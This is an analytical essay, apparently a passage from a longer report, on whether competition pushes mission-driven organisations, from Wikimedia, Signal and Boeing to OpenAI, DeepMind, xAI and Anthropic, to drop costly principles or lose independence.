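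In the year to June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation received about $184 million in donations and spent about $190 million. It covered the difference with investment income and $8.3 million from a service that sells companies fast, reliable access to Wikipedia's data. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, reported that the foundation's revenue was a record and that the data service had its first full year of profit.

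The current threat comes from search engines and AI assistants that answer questions using Wikipedia's articles, so readers don't need to visit the site. Human page views were about 8% lower in March to August 2025 than a year earlier, according to Diff's *Wikipédia à l'heure des innovations numériques* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* describes a University of Washington working paper which estimates that the AI summaries Google introduced in 2024 reduced visits from search engines to English Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes that the data can isolate the effect of its summaries.

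The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms that human readership is still falling but gives no figure, partly because the foundation protects readers' privacy on principle. It regularly discards detailed records of their activity, so it can't apply its latest method of detecting bots to data more than 90 days old. Fewer visitors mean fewer potential editors and donors. A rival could therefore weaken Wikipedia without offering a better encyclopedia, and the damage might take years to appear in the financial accounts.

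Signal is a messaging app whose makers promise that only the sender and recipient can read a message. It carries no advertising and collects almost no data about its users, so it can't earn money the way most free apps do. Its main rival is WhatsApp, which Meta owns. WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton left Meta (then Facebook) and helped set up the nonprofit Signal Foundation in 2018 with an interest-free $50 million loan, which had grown to $105 million by the end of that year.

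In 2023, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, estimated that the app would need about $50 million a year by 2025. At that rate, Acton's loan would last about two years, so Signal also depends on donations from its users. In 2025, it introduced its first subscription, a paid option for storing backups. It has not weakened its encryption to raise money, and Whittaker has said that Signal would leave a country rather than weaken it under legal pressure.

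Signal's encryption reached far more people through WhatsApp than through Signal itself. WhatsApp finished adopting it in 2016, when it had about a billion users. This is a clear case of the race to the top, although WhatsApp still collects much more information than Signal about who contacts whom.

### Nonprofits with better-funded rivals

Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded edX in 2012 and committed $30 million each. edX offered university courses online, many of them free, on software that anyone could reuse. Its chief rival was Coursera, a company that two Stanford professors founded the same year. Coursera raised venture capital, then another $519 million when it went public in March 2021.

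edX began to compromise before it lost its independence. In late 2018, it started charging for graded assignments in many courses that had been free. In June 2021, Harvard and MIT agreed to sell it for $800 million to 2U, a listed company that ran online degrees for universities. They explained that commercial rivals were investing on a scale that a nonprofit would struggle to match. The money went to another nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative, which works to widen access to education.

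2U borrowed $475 million to help pay for edX, which Harvard and MIT had sold because it couldn't grow fast enough as a nonprofit. 2U's business then weakened, and it filed for bankruptcy in July 2024. Its creditors took over the company, which continued to run edX. 2U failed because it had borrowed too much to grow, and Amodei warned Patel of the same danger in buying computing power.

One Laptop per Child was a nonprofit that aimed to give children in poor countries a sturdy $100 laptop. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT announced the project in 2005, and companies including Google and the chipmaker AMD paid for the early work. The nonprofit planned to sell to governments in very large orders, and Negroponte spoke of shipping at least 100 million laptops within a few years. When mass production began in 2007, each laptop cost about $188.

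Intel, AMD's main competitor, had launched its own cheap laptop for schools, the Classmate. Intel joined One Laptop per Child's board in July 2007 but left six months later after a dispute over whether it should stop promoting the Classmate. In 2008, Portugal ordered 500,000 computers based on Intel's design. The same year, One Laptop per Child agreed to offer Microsoft's Windows on a machine it had designed around free software. The nonprofit laid off half its staff in January 2009 and eventually delivered between two and three million laptops. A related association continued on a smaller scale.

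One Laptop per Child's laptops had problems besides competition from Intel. An evaluation in 319 Peruvian schools found that they did not improve test scores in mathematics or language. Governments also had to pay for repairs, electricity and teacher training. Without a rival, the project might have sold more laptops, but it would not necessarily have done more for children's education.

### Companies with ordinary shareholders

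Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012. The nonprofit B Lab certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy went public in April 2015, and Amazon opened a competing store for handmade goods that October. To keep its certification, B Lab's rules required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation, a change that would have needed shareholders' approval.

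In May 2017, a hedge fund called black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, publicly criticised the company's spending and weak share price. The board replaced the chief executive, and Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff within two months. That November, Etsy announced that it would let its B Corp certificate lapse, because keeping it would require a change of legal form that would be complicated and untested for a listed company. Sales on its marketplaces rose from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2019.

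Etsy withdrew a costly public commitment under pressure, which is evidence for the convergence claim. But it is weaker proof that investors destroy a company's mission than is often claimed. Etsy had already loosened its central principle in 2013, two years before it went public, when it let sellers use outside manufacturers. It also kept some environmental commitments after 2017, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from shipping.

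Boeing had long been known for careful engineering, though it had no founding mission beyond its business. In December 2010, its European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing model with new engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been leaning towards an all-new aircraft, which would have taken until about the end of the decade. In July 2011, American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, and Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s.

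The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual didn't describe it. Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training, or $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft.

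Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost at $18.6 billion. A committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the pressure to compete with Airbus, among other causes. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure.

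Competition may have harmed safety at Boeing because the company's safety culture was already weak. Many critics date that culture's decline to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, when they think managers began to put financial targets ahead of engineering. Airbus faced the same competition without a comparable disaster.

### Which features go with survival and convergence

| Organisation | Principle | What it cost | Main rivals | Source of money | Who held the votes | Outcome |
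|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | A web that no single company controls | Maintaining its own browser engine | Google, Apple, Microsoft | Mainly Google | A nonprofit foundation | Independent, but with few users and some weaker promises |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Free knowledge without advertising | Advertising income | Encarta and Knol, now AI assistants | Mainly donations | A board partly chosen by volunteers | Independent and financially strong, but losing readers |
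| Signal | Private messages | Income from advertising and data | WhatsApp | A founder's loan and donations | A nonprofit board | Independent, with its main promise intact |
| edX | Open access to university courses | Fees and outside investment | Coursera | Two universities and course fees | The two universities | Sold to 2U, which later went bankrupt |
| One Laptop per Child | Cheap laptops for poor children | Profit and richer customers | Intel | Corporate sponsors and government orders | A nonprofit board | Far below its target, then mostly wound down |
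| Etsy | Social and environmental standards | Staff, spending and a change of legal form | Amazon | Sellers' fees and public investors | Ordinary shareholders | Independent and larger, without its certificate |
| Boeing | Careful engineering | Time, testing and pilot training | Airbus | Aircraft sales | Ordinary shareholders | Independent, after two fatal crashes |

The need for outside capital fits best as an explanation for edX, whose owners sold because they couldn't or wouldn't match commercial investment. Wikimedia has never needed investors and has kept its main principle. But Etsy was not short of cash when it dropped its certificate, and Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back its shares between 2013 and 2019. Neither had to give up a principle to pay its bills. Shareholders can press a company to change even when it doesn't need new money from them, and managers may put profit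 first without being asked.

The cost of staying competitive predicts market position better than it predicts survival. Signal's service costs about $50 million a year, and Wikimedia spends about $190 million. Mozilla planned to spend about $650 million in 2026 and still had only a small share of browser users. Part of the reason is that Google, Apple and Microsoft install their own browsers on the devices people buy. A safety-focused AI developer could similarly make an excellent model and lose customers to a model that comes with their office software.

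Who controlled the votes explains which organizations were exposed to takeover or pressure from investors. A hedge fund could not buy 2% of Wikimedia and demand that it run advertising, for example. But keeping votes away from investors doesn't stop the people in charge from changing an organization's direction. Harvard and MIT chose to sell edX, and nonprofit control didn't prevent OpenAI's later conversion. Mozilla's owner has never changed, yet a company that supplies its revenue could harm it more than most shareholders could.

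The clearest difference between the organizations that lasted and those that did not is whether their users or donors wanted the principle itself. People use Signal because it is private, and donors pay for Wikipedia because it is free and carries no advertising. Etsy's buyers wanted handmade goods, but probably few of them chose it for its B Corp certificate. Airlines certainly wanted safe aircraft, but the price of simulator training was easier for them to see than the effects of a hidden design decision.

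Inferring this demand from survival would be circular, so donations are a useful separate measure. Wikimedia's donors gave about $184 million in a year. Mozilla says the Mozilla Foundation received $7.8 million in donations and grants in 2023, a little over 1% of Firefox's income the following year. Those gifts pay for charitable programmes rather than the browser, so they understate public support for Firefox. Still, Mozilla is now looking for users beyond advocates of privacy and the open web, which suggests that there aren't enough of those advocates.

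Mozilla doesn't fit any of these rules well. Its browser, Firefox, has lost about four-fifths of its peak desktop share, which is a commercial failure by the usual measure, but Mozilla's income has grown and its owner is still a nonprofit. It survives because Google, its largest competitor, pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Boeing doesn't fit either. It had money, loyal customers and only one serious rival, which should have left it room to be careful, but its managers spent the money on other things.

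### What seven chosen histories can prove

Five of the seven organisations kept their independence. This section covers these seven because they are famous and well documented, and no complete list of mission-driven organisations exists, so their survival rate can't be generalised to the rest. Even with a random sample of seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

Organisations that last tend to be better known than those that close, so judging by well-known cases overstates the survival rate, an error called survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 mission-driven technology organisations start up and only 100 last twenty years. A writer who has heard of half the survivors but only 2% of the 900 that closed knows of 50 survivors and 18 failures, and would conclude that about three-quarters survive, when the true figure is one in ten. Nonprofits that built a browser, encyclopedia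 or messaging app and closed after two years left few records to study.

Scandals are also over-represented, because they attract inquiries and news coverage. Boeing is on the list because two of its aircraft crashed and investigators then published its internal messages. When managers under the same pressure delay a product and nothing goes wrong, there is no inquiry and usually no book. Etsy's lapse made news, but another company's renewal of its certificate would not have.

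The two biases affect different claims, so they don't cancel out. Having too many survivors in the sample makes the elimination claim look weaker than it is, and having too many scandals makes the convergence claim look stronger than it is. A few cases can still disprove a universal rule. Wikipedia outlasted rivals from Microsoft and Google without taking up advertising, so competition doesn't always eliminate organisations with other goals or force them to converge.

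### The closest case to a frontier AI developer

Like Anthropic, Mozilla depends financially on Google while competing with it. But Google pays Mozilla for access to users, while Anthropic pays Google for cloud computing. Mozilla also doesn't have to finance rapid growth. Its planned spending for 2026 is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's computing commitments.

Boeing is the closest parallel to an AI developer overall. It made an expensive and complicated product that few other companies could make, and its customers couldn't fully check whether it was safe. The careful option was a new aircraft, which would have reached airlines years after Airbus's. An AI developer that holds back a model may likewise lose customers to one already on sale. Boeing made a series of commercial promises about dates, training and price, and each left less room for caution, without anyone having to decide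 that safety no longer mattered. An AI developer that orders computing power years ahead on the assumption of fast growth also limits what it can later postpone.

Boeing needed government approval before it could sell the aircraft, whereas frontier AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks and judge whether they have met them. Government review did not prevent Boeing's failure, partly because the regulator had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Crash investigators can also usually establish within months why an aircraft went down, but it may be hard to trace a cyberattack or a biological weapon to advice from a particular model. Both differences suggest that an AI developer could cut corners for longer without facing consequences.

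Other differences favour the AI developer. Boeing's shareholders could choose its whole board, while Anthropic's trust generally elects most of its directors. Boeing was committed to an airframe for decades, but a developer that finds a fault can withdraw or retrain a model in weeks if it is willing to lose the revenue. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about the technology. But some Boeing engineers objected to the 737 MAX without stopping it, so a developer's staff also need some way to delay a release.

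## OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI: how their founding arrangements changed

OpenAI's founders meant to give its board the power to stop a dangerous release. In November 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, described the plan to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The new nonprofit's bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk answered that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. A month later they announced OpenAI as a nonprofit anyway.

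DeepMind and xAI also started with promises that most companies don't make. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google on condition that nobody used its technology for weapons, and Musk registered xAI as a company with a legal duty to benefit society. The arrangements at OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI have all since changed. Competition helps explain why, but so do ambition, personal quarrels, badly designed safeguards and the price of computing power, which would have been high even without rivals.

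### OpenAI as a nonprofit

Competing with Google was part of OpenAI's purpose from the beginning. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Both sides chose what to publish with a trial in mind, though much of what they released is unflattering to both.

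On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, to $275,000. That was still far below the market, and one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. These researchers were evidently willing to accept much lower pay to work on the mission, as Besley and Ghatak's model of motivated employees would predict.

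Computers were a bigger problem for OpenAI than salaries. In February 2016, the researcher Ilya Sutskever thought large clusters mattered less than the ideas of top people. By June 2017, he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown tenfold to a hundredfold. This change was partly a discovery about the technology, which would have raised OpenAI's costs even without competition from Google. But a month later, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results each year. OpenAI was choosing to compete, which committed it to keeping pace with Google's spending.

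OpenAI's immediate costs were modest. Sutskever's plan to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in notes published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that OpenAI needed no more than $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't speed up the work at that point. Brockman and Sutskever believed donors could supply hundreds of millions, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors in total, according to OpenAI (2024).

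So donations might have covered another year or two, but not the billions of dollars a year that everyone involved expected to need later. The founders gave up on a pure nonprofit because of that forecast.

OpenAI's founders then disagreed over who would run the for-profit company that was to replace the nonprofit. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step, but wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could end with one person controlling AGI. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

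In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, argued to him that OpenAI had nothing comparable to Google's funding. Running DeepMind in 2016 had cost about $250 million, excluding computing power, which was little more than 1% of the roughly $20 billion profit Google's parent had earned. Karpathy added that OpenAI might even be helping Google for free by publishing its research. He thought that becoming a for-profit would attract investment, but that the investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions. He preferred attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and so did Musk, who left OpenAI's board in February when the others refused.

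That December, Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk's forecast is a very plain version of the elimination claim, though he already wanted the kind of change he said was necessary. We can't know whether he was right, because OpenAI did change its resources dramatically by no longer being only a nonprofit.

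Before doing so, it published a charter in April 2018 with an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The clause is weakly drafted because OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI. OpenAI has never invoked it. A new statement of principles in April 2026 left the clause out, Index.vn reported, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

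### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that its nonprofit controlled and that could take investment. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it.

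OpenAI (2019) attributed the change to a need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. A franker draft, which Altman had sent Musk five days earlier, said that the founders had considered an ordinary for-profit but "were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". OpenAI cut that sentence from the published version.

The announcement also described an organisation that developed technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. OpenAI began selling access to its models in June 2020. It had few competitors for that business at the time, so the cost of computing probably explains the change better than competition does. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that GPT-3, released in 2020, required more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two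 years earlier. It also puts the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions, which seems too high because OpenAI had raised only a little over $1 billion by then.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

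The promise covered a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, which would be only 0.7% of the total three years later if that total tripled every year. Even so, people familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never received its share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team together, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic.

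A promise to do research is usually easier to keep than a promise to wait, but OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research failed within a year. Chips were so scarce in 2023 that using them for safety left fewer for ChatGPT's customers or the next model. Competition made that trade-off harder, but a monopolist with ChatGPT's growth would have faced it too. OpenAI had also published no schedule for providing the computing power and no way for outsiders to check, so breaking the promise had little consequence until the people it was made to resigned.

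### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and no investor had a vote. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers, offered to hire them all. The board asked Dario Amodei whether he would take over and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

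Competition does not explain Altman's dismissal well, because the dispute was about whether the directors could believe him. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about safety, the pace of development or finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different emphasis in 2024, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, among other things, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors also handled the dismissal badly and gave the staff almost no explanation.

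The reversal followed a threat by staff to leave, which was credible because a company with the same computers was ready to employ them the following week. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, applies Hart and Zingales's idea of amoral drift to cases like this. On its account, AI start-ups depend so heavily on large technology companies and on scarce staff who hold shares that these "superstakeholders" can push a company away from its mission without owning a majority of it. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Critics have argued that money explains the employees' loyalty to Altman. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI called this an "outrageous claim" with no support. The staff's own letter can't settle the dispute, because employees motivated by devotion and employees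 motivated by money would both have signed it.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's history for Hermle's view that suppliers have leverage without votes. It also points to a gap in the governance design, since the founders had written rules to stop investors from overriding the mission but none for a situation in which the board had the votes to act and could not retain the staff.

### The 2025 conversion

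News outlets reported in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit. That December, OpenAI said investors would provide the capital it needed but wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a letter in May 2025, it added that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

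The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, oversee charities and could have tried to block the plan. After months of talks and a public campaign by charities and former employees, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, agreed that the talks had changed the plan and wrote in October that OpenAI was better for it.

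OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held 47%. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the profit caps. If those caps had added up to $1 trillion, for example, and the company eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. With caps at that level, the new terms are better for the nonprofit only if total payouts stay below about $1.35 trillion. A warrant narrows the gap by giving it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the nonprofit still gave up the most in the case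 the caps were meant for, where AGI produces larger profits than any company has ever made.

In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, Taylor and Altman (2025) justify dropping the cap by saying that it made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is partly reasonable, since rivals make astronomical profits for any one company less likely. But OpenAI also withdrew the commitment just as keeping it became a disadvantage.

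The attorneys general got a good deal in return for not objecting. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the main terms:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
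- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
- California must have 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or of mission.

The second and third terms are stronger than ordinary benefit-corporation law requires, and close to what Altman had proposed to Musk in 2015. The doubt is about who would use them, because seven of the eight foundation directors OpenAI lists also serve on the company's board. Kolter is the exception, and a second director was to leave the company's board within a year. The foundation can also give up the special shares that carry its control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who calls the control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board had overruled the company's leader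 once, in November 2023, but that episode offers little reassurance.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, judged the final structure against that plan. It said that how OpenAI used its new arrangements might matter more than their legal form.

### The verdict and the delayed listing

Musk first sued in 2024, arguing that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed a charity for their own gain. The case reached a jury in Oakland in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. According to DW, the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

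The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff. Both sides would have found support in Brockman's notes from 2017. He wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk, and also that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI replies that it never accepted Musk's terms and so never deceived him.

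A short deadline for suing works better for a missing payment than for a mission that changes over seven years, because a donor may not realize that anything serious has happened until the deadline has passed. In OpenAI's case, that left the attorneys general as the only outsiders who had managed to change its course.

In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety". He said the company's complicated structure let it make decisions against its shareholders' obvious interests. At the end of the month, according to *OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe* (Raj, 2026), he told reporters that listing while capabilities were changing so rapidly could pressure OpenAI to put investors'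 expectations ahead of safety.

Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but he gave up very little by delaying OpenAI's listing, so the delay is not much evidence against the convergence claim. OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting in June, after SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled, according to a New York Times report that Ma cites. The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026) adds that the finance chief had told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if business went well. By the end of September, the company was also looking for at least $30 billion from private investors.

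### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI safely. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders obtained two unusual conditions: a ban on military and surveillance uses of DeepMind's technology, and an ethics board to oversee it. DeepMind later sought independence from Google.

Google never published the names of the board's members. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters. A few months later, Musk helped found OpenAI, a competitor.

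DeepMind's leaders then spent several years trying to separate legally from Google and adopt a structure closer to a nonprofit's. They argued that no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. It had been paying for DeepMind's heavy losses, and in 2019 alone had written off £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt, so its managers were understandably unwilling to give it up. An owner with no competitors might also have refused. The founders had made the mistake of selling all their shares before asking for control, which left them with no threat except to resign.

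Competition did cause the next change. ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's managers, and in April 2023 they merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, to pool staff and chips. The merger ended what remained of DeepMind's separateness, but it also put Hassabis in charge of all of Google's frontier models. He had worried about AGI since before the sale, and he now had far more influence than he would have had at an independent DeepMind.

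Google dropped the ban on military uses when it became an obstacle. In February 2025, the company removed from its AI principles a general pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis and one other executive signed an explanation in which they referred to a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They had in mind rivalry between countries as much as between companies. Google was also not short of money, so it can't claim it needed military customers to stay in business.

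### xAI

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", was vague enough to allow almost anything. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an annual outside assessment of the company's progress.

xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At about that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. Few people noticed xAI's change, and OpenAI's letter of May 2025 still described xAI as a public benefit corporation. That month, Altman also told his staff that the form had become standard for AGI companies, and gave xAI as one of his two examples from the industry.

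It is unclear why xAI gave up its public-benefit status, which is only known to have required a yearly report. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, so investors may have asked for the change, but nobody has shown that they did. But investors have put far more into Anthropic, which kept its status, and OpenAI adopted the form partly to attract investors. The episode does show that the legal form offers little protection when one person controls the company and can revoke it.

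SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and listed on the stock market in June, most likely to pay for data centres. xAI was spending heavily and earning little, while SpaceX was profitable enough to raise more money than xAI could alone. Musk controlled both companies, so xAI remained under his control after the takeover.

### The four tests applied

| Test | OpenAI | DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
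| Loss of independence | No, though Microsoft held about 27% after the conversion | Yes, in 2014, and more completely in 2023 | Yes, to another of Musk's companies in 2026 |
| Loss of frontier position | No | No, with Google's money | Still training large models, but not among the leaders |
| Withdrawal of costly commitments | Yes: the profit cap and Superalignment's computing power | Yes: the ban on military uses | It withdrew a commitment that cost it little |
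| Transfer of control to investors | Not on paper, though staff and Microsoft overrode the board in 2023 | Yes, to Google | No, Musk kept control |

The elimination claim fits these three cases poorly. OpenAI and DeepMind have stayed at the frontier for a decade, and DeepMind gave up its independence while it was doing well. xAI came closest to being unable to continue alone, but it had abandoned its public purpose nearly two years earlier.

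The evidence supports the convergence claim much better, at least for OpenAI and DeepMind, though the pressure on each came from a different source. OpenAI needed outside capital, and investors bargained for changes. DeepMind's parent could pay for everything, and DeepMind lost its conditions because it had nothing left to bargain with. Both companies' founders also wanted to be first to AGI, which made them depend on whoever could pay for the computers. A laboratory content to study safety on other people's models would have needed much less from Google or Microsoft.

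### Whether the mission needed the capital

OpenAI responds that it needed capital to pursue its mission. In its 2025 letter, the company argues that without more money for computing and staff, "far better funded for-profit enterprises" with no commitment to safe AI would have overtaken it. Hassabis has likewise said that he sold DeepMind partly to spend his time on research instead of fundraising.

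The factual part of the defence is correct. Donors were never going to give billions of dollars a year, and nobody has trained a frontier model on donations. In early 2018, Brockman found that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

The weaker step in the argument is from staying at the frontier to fulfilling the mission. The charter said that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, which justifies raising almost any amount of money on almost any terms. But it also counted the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helped others to build safe AGI, so OpenAI could have stayed small. Its leaders have consistently acted on the first statement, although Brockman had seen the danger and wrote in the same 2018 email that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

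The attorneys general's intervention came close to testing how much of its founding arrangement OpenAI had to give up to raise capital. In 2024, OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control, and Altman said the following May that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025). The attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and OpenAI still raised $110 billion in March 2026. Investors had wanted ordinary shares without a cap and got them, but they didn't need the nonprofit to lose control as well. OpenAI had therefore been prepared to give up more than the capital required. Investors may, however, have accepted the nonprofit's control because they had seen its board fire Altman in 2023 and reinstate him within days.

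## Anthropic: what its principles have cost and what it has kept

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They set up Anthropic in early 2021. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't.

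In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic's founders hoped to lower the risk from the whole industry through a race to the top. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, so Anthropic has to compete hard to carry out its mission. The cases where it had to choose between safety and growth are therefore the informative ones.

### Customers, investors and releases

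Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, explains that the company didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which became the name most people associate with AI chatbots. Nobody can say how much of the chatbot market Anthropic would have won with an earlier release, but holding Claude back was probably the most expensive decision the company has made on principle.

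Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot did little for the world, since ChatGPT started the rush a few months later anyway. Google was also holding back a chatbot at the time, largely because it feared embarrassing mistakes, so a company could wait without sharing Anthropic's principles.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies operated. It already barred customers inside China, but foreign subsidiaries had been able to buy access. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 6% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time.

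That is a substantial sacrifice, but Anthropic also stood to benefit from it. Stopping competitors from copying Claude protects its business, and taking a hard line on China was popular in Washington. If Anthropic hoped to win the government's goodwill, it had little success. The Pentagon declared it a security risk less than six months later.

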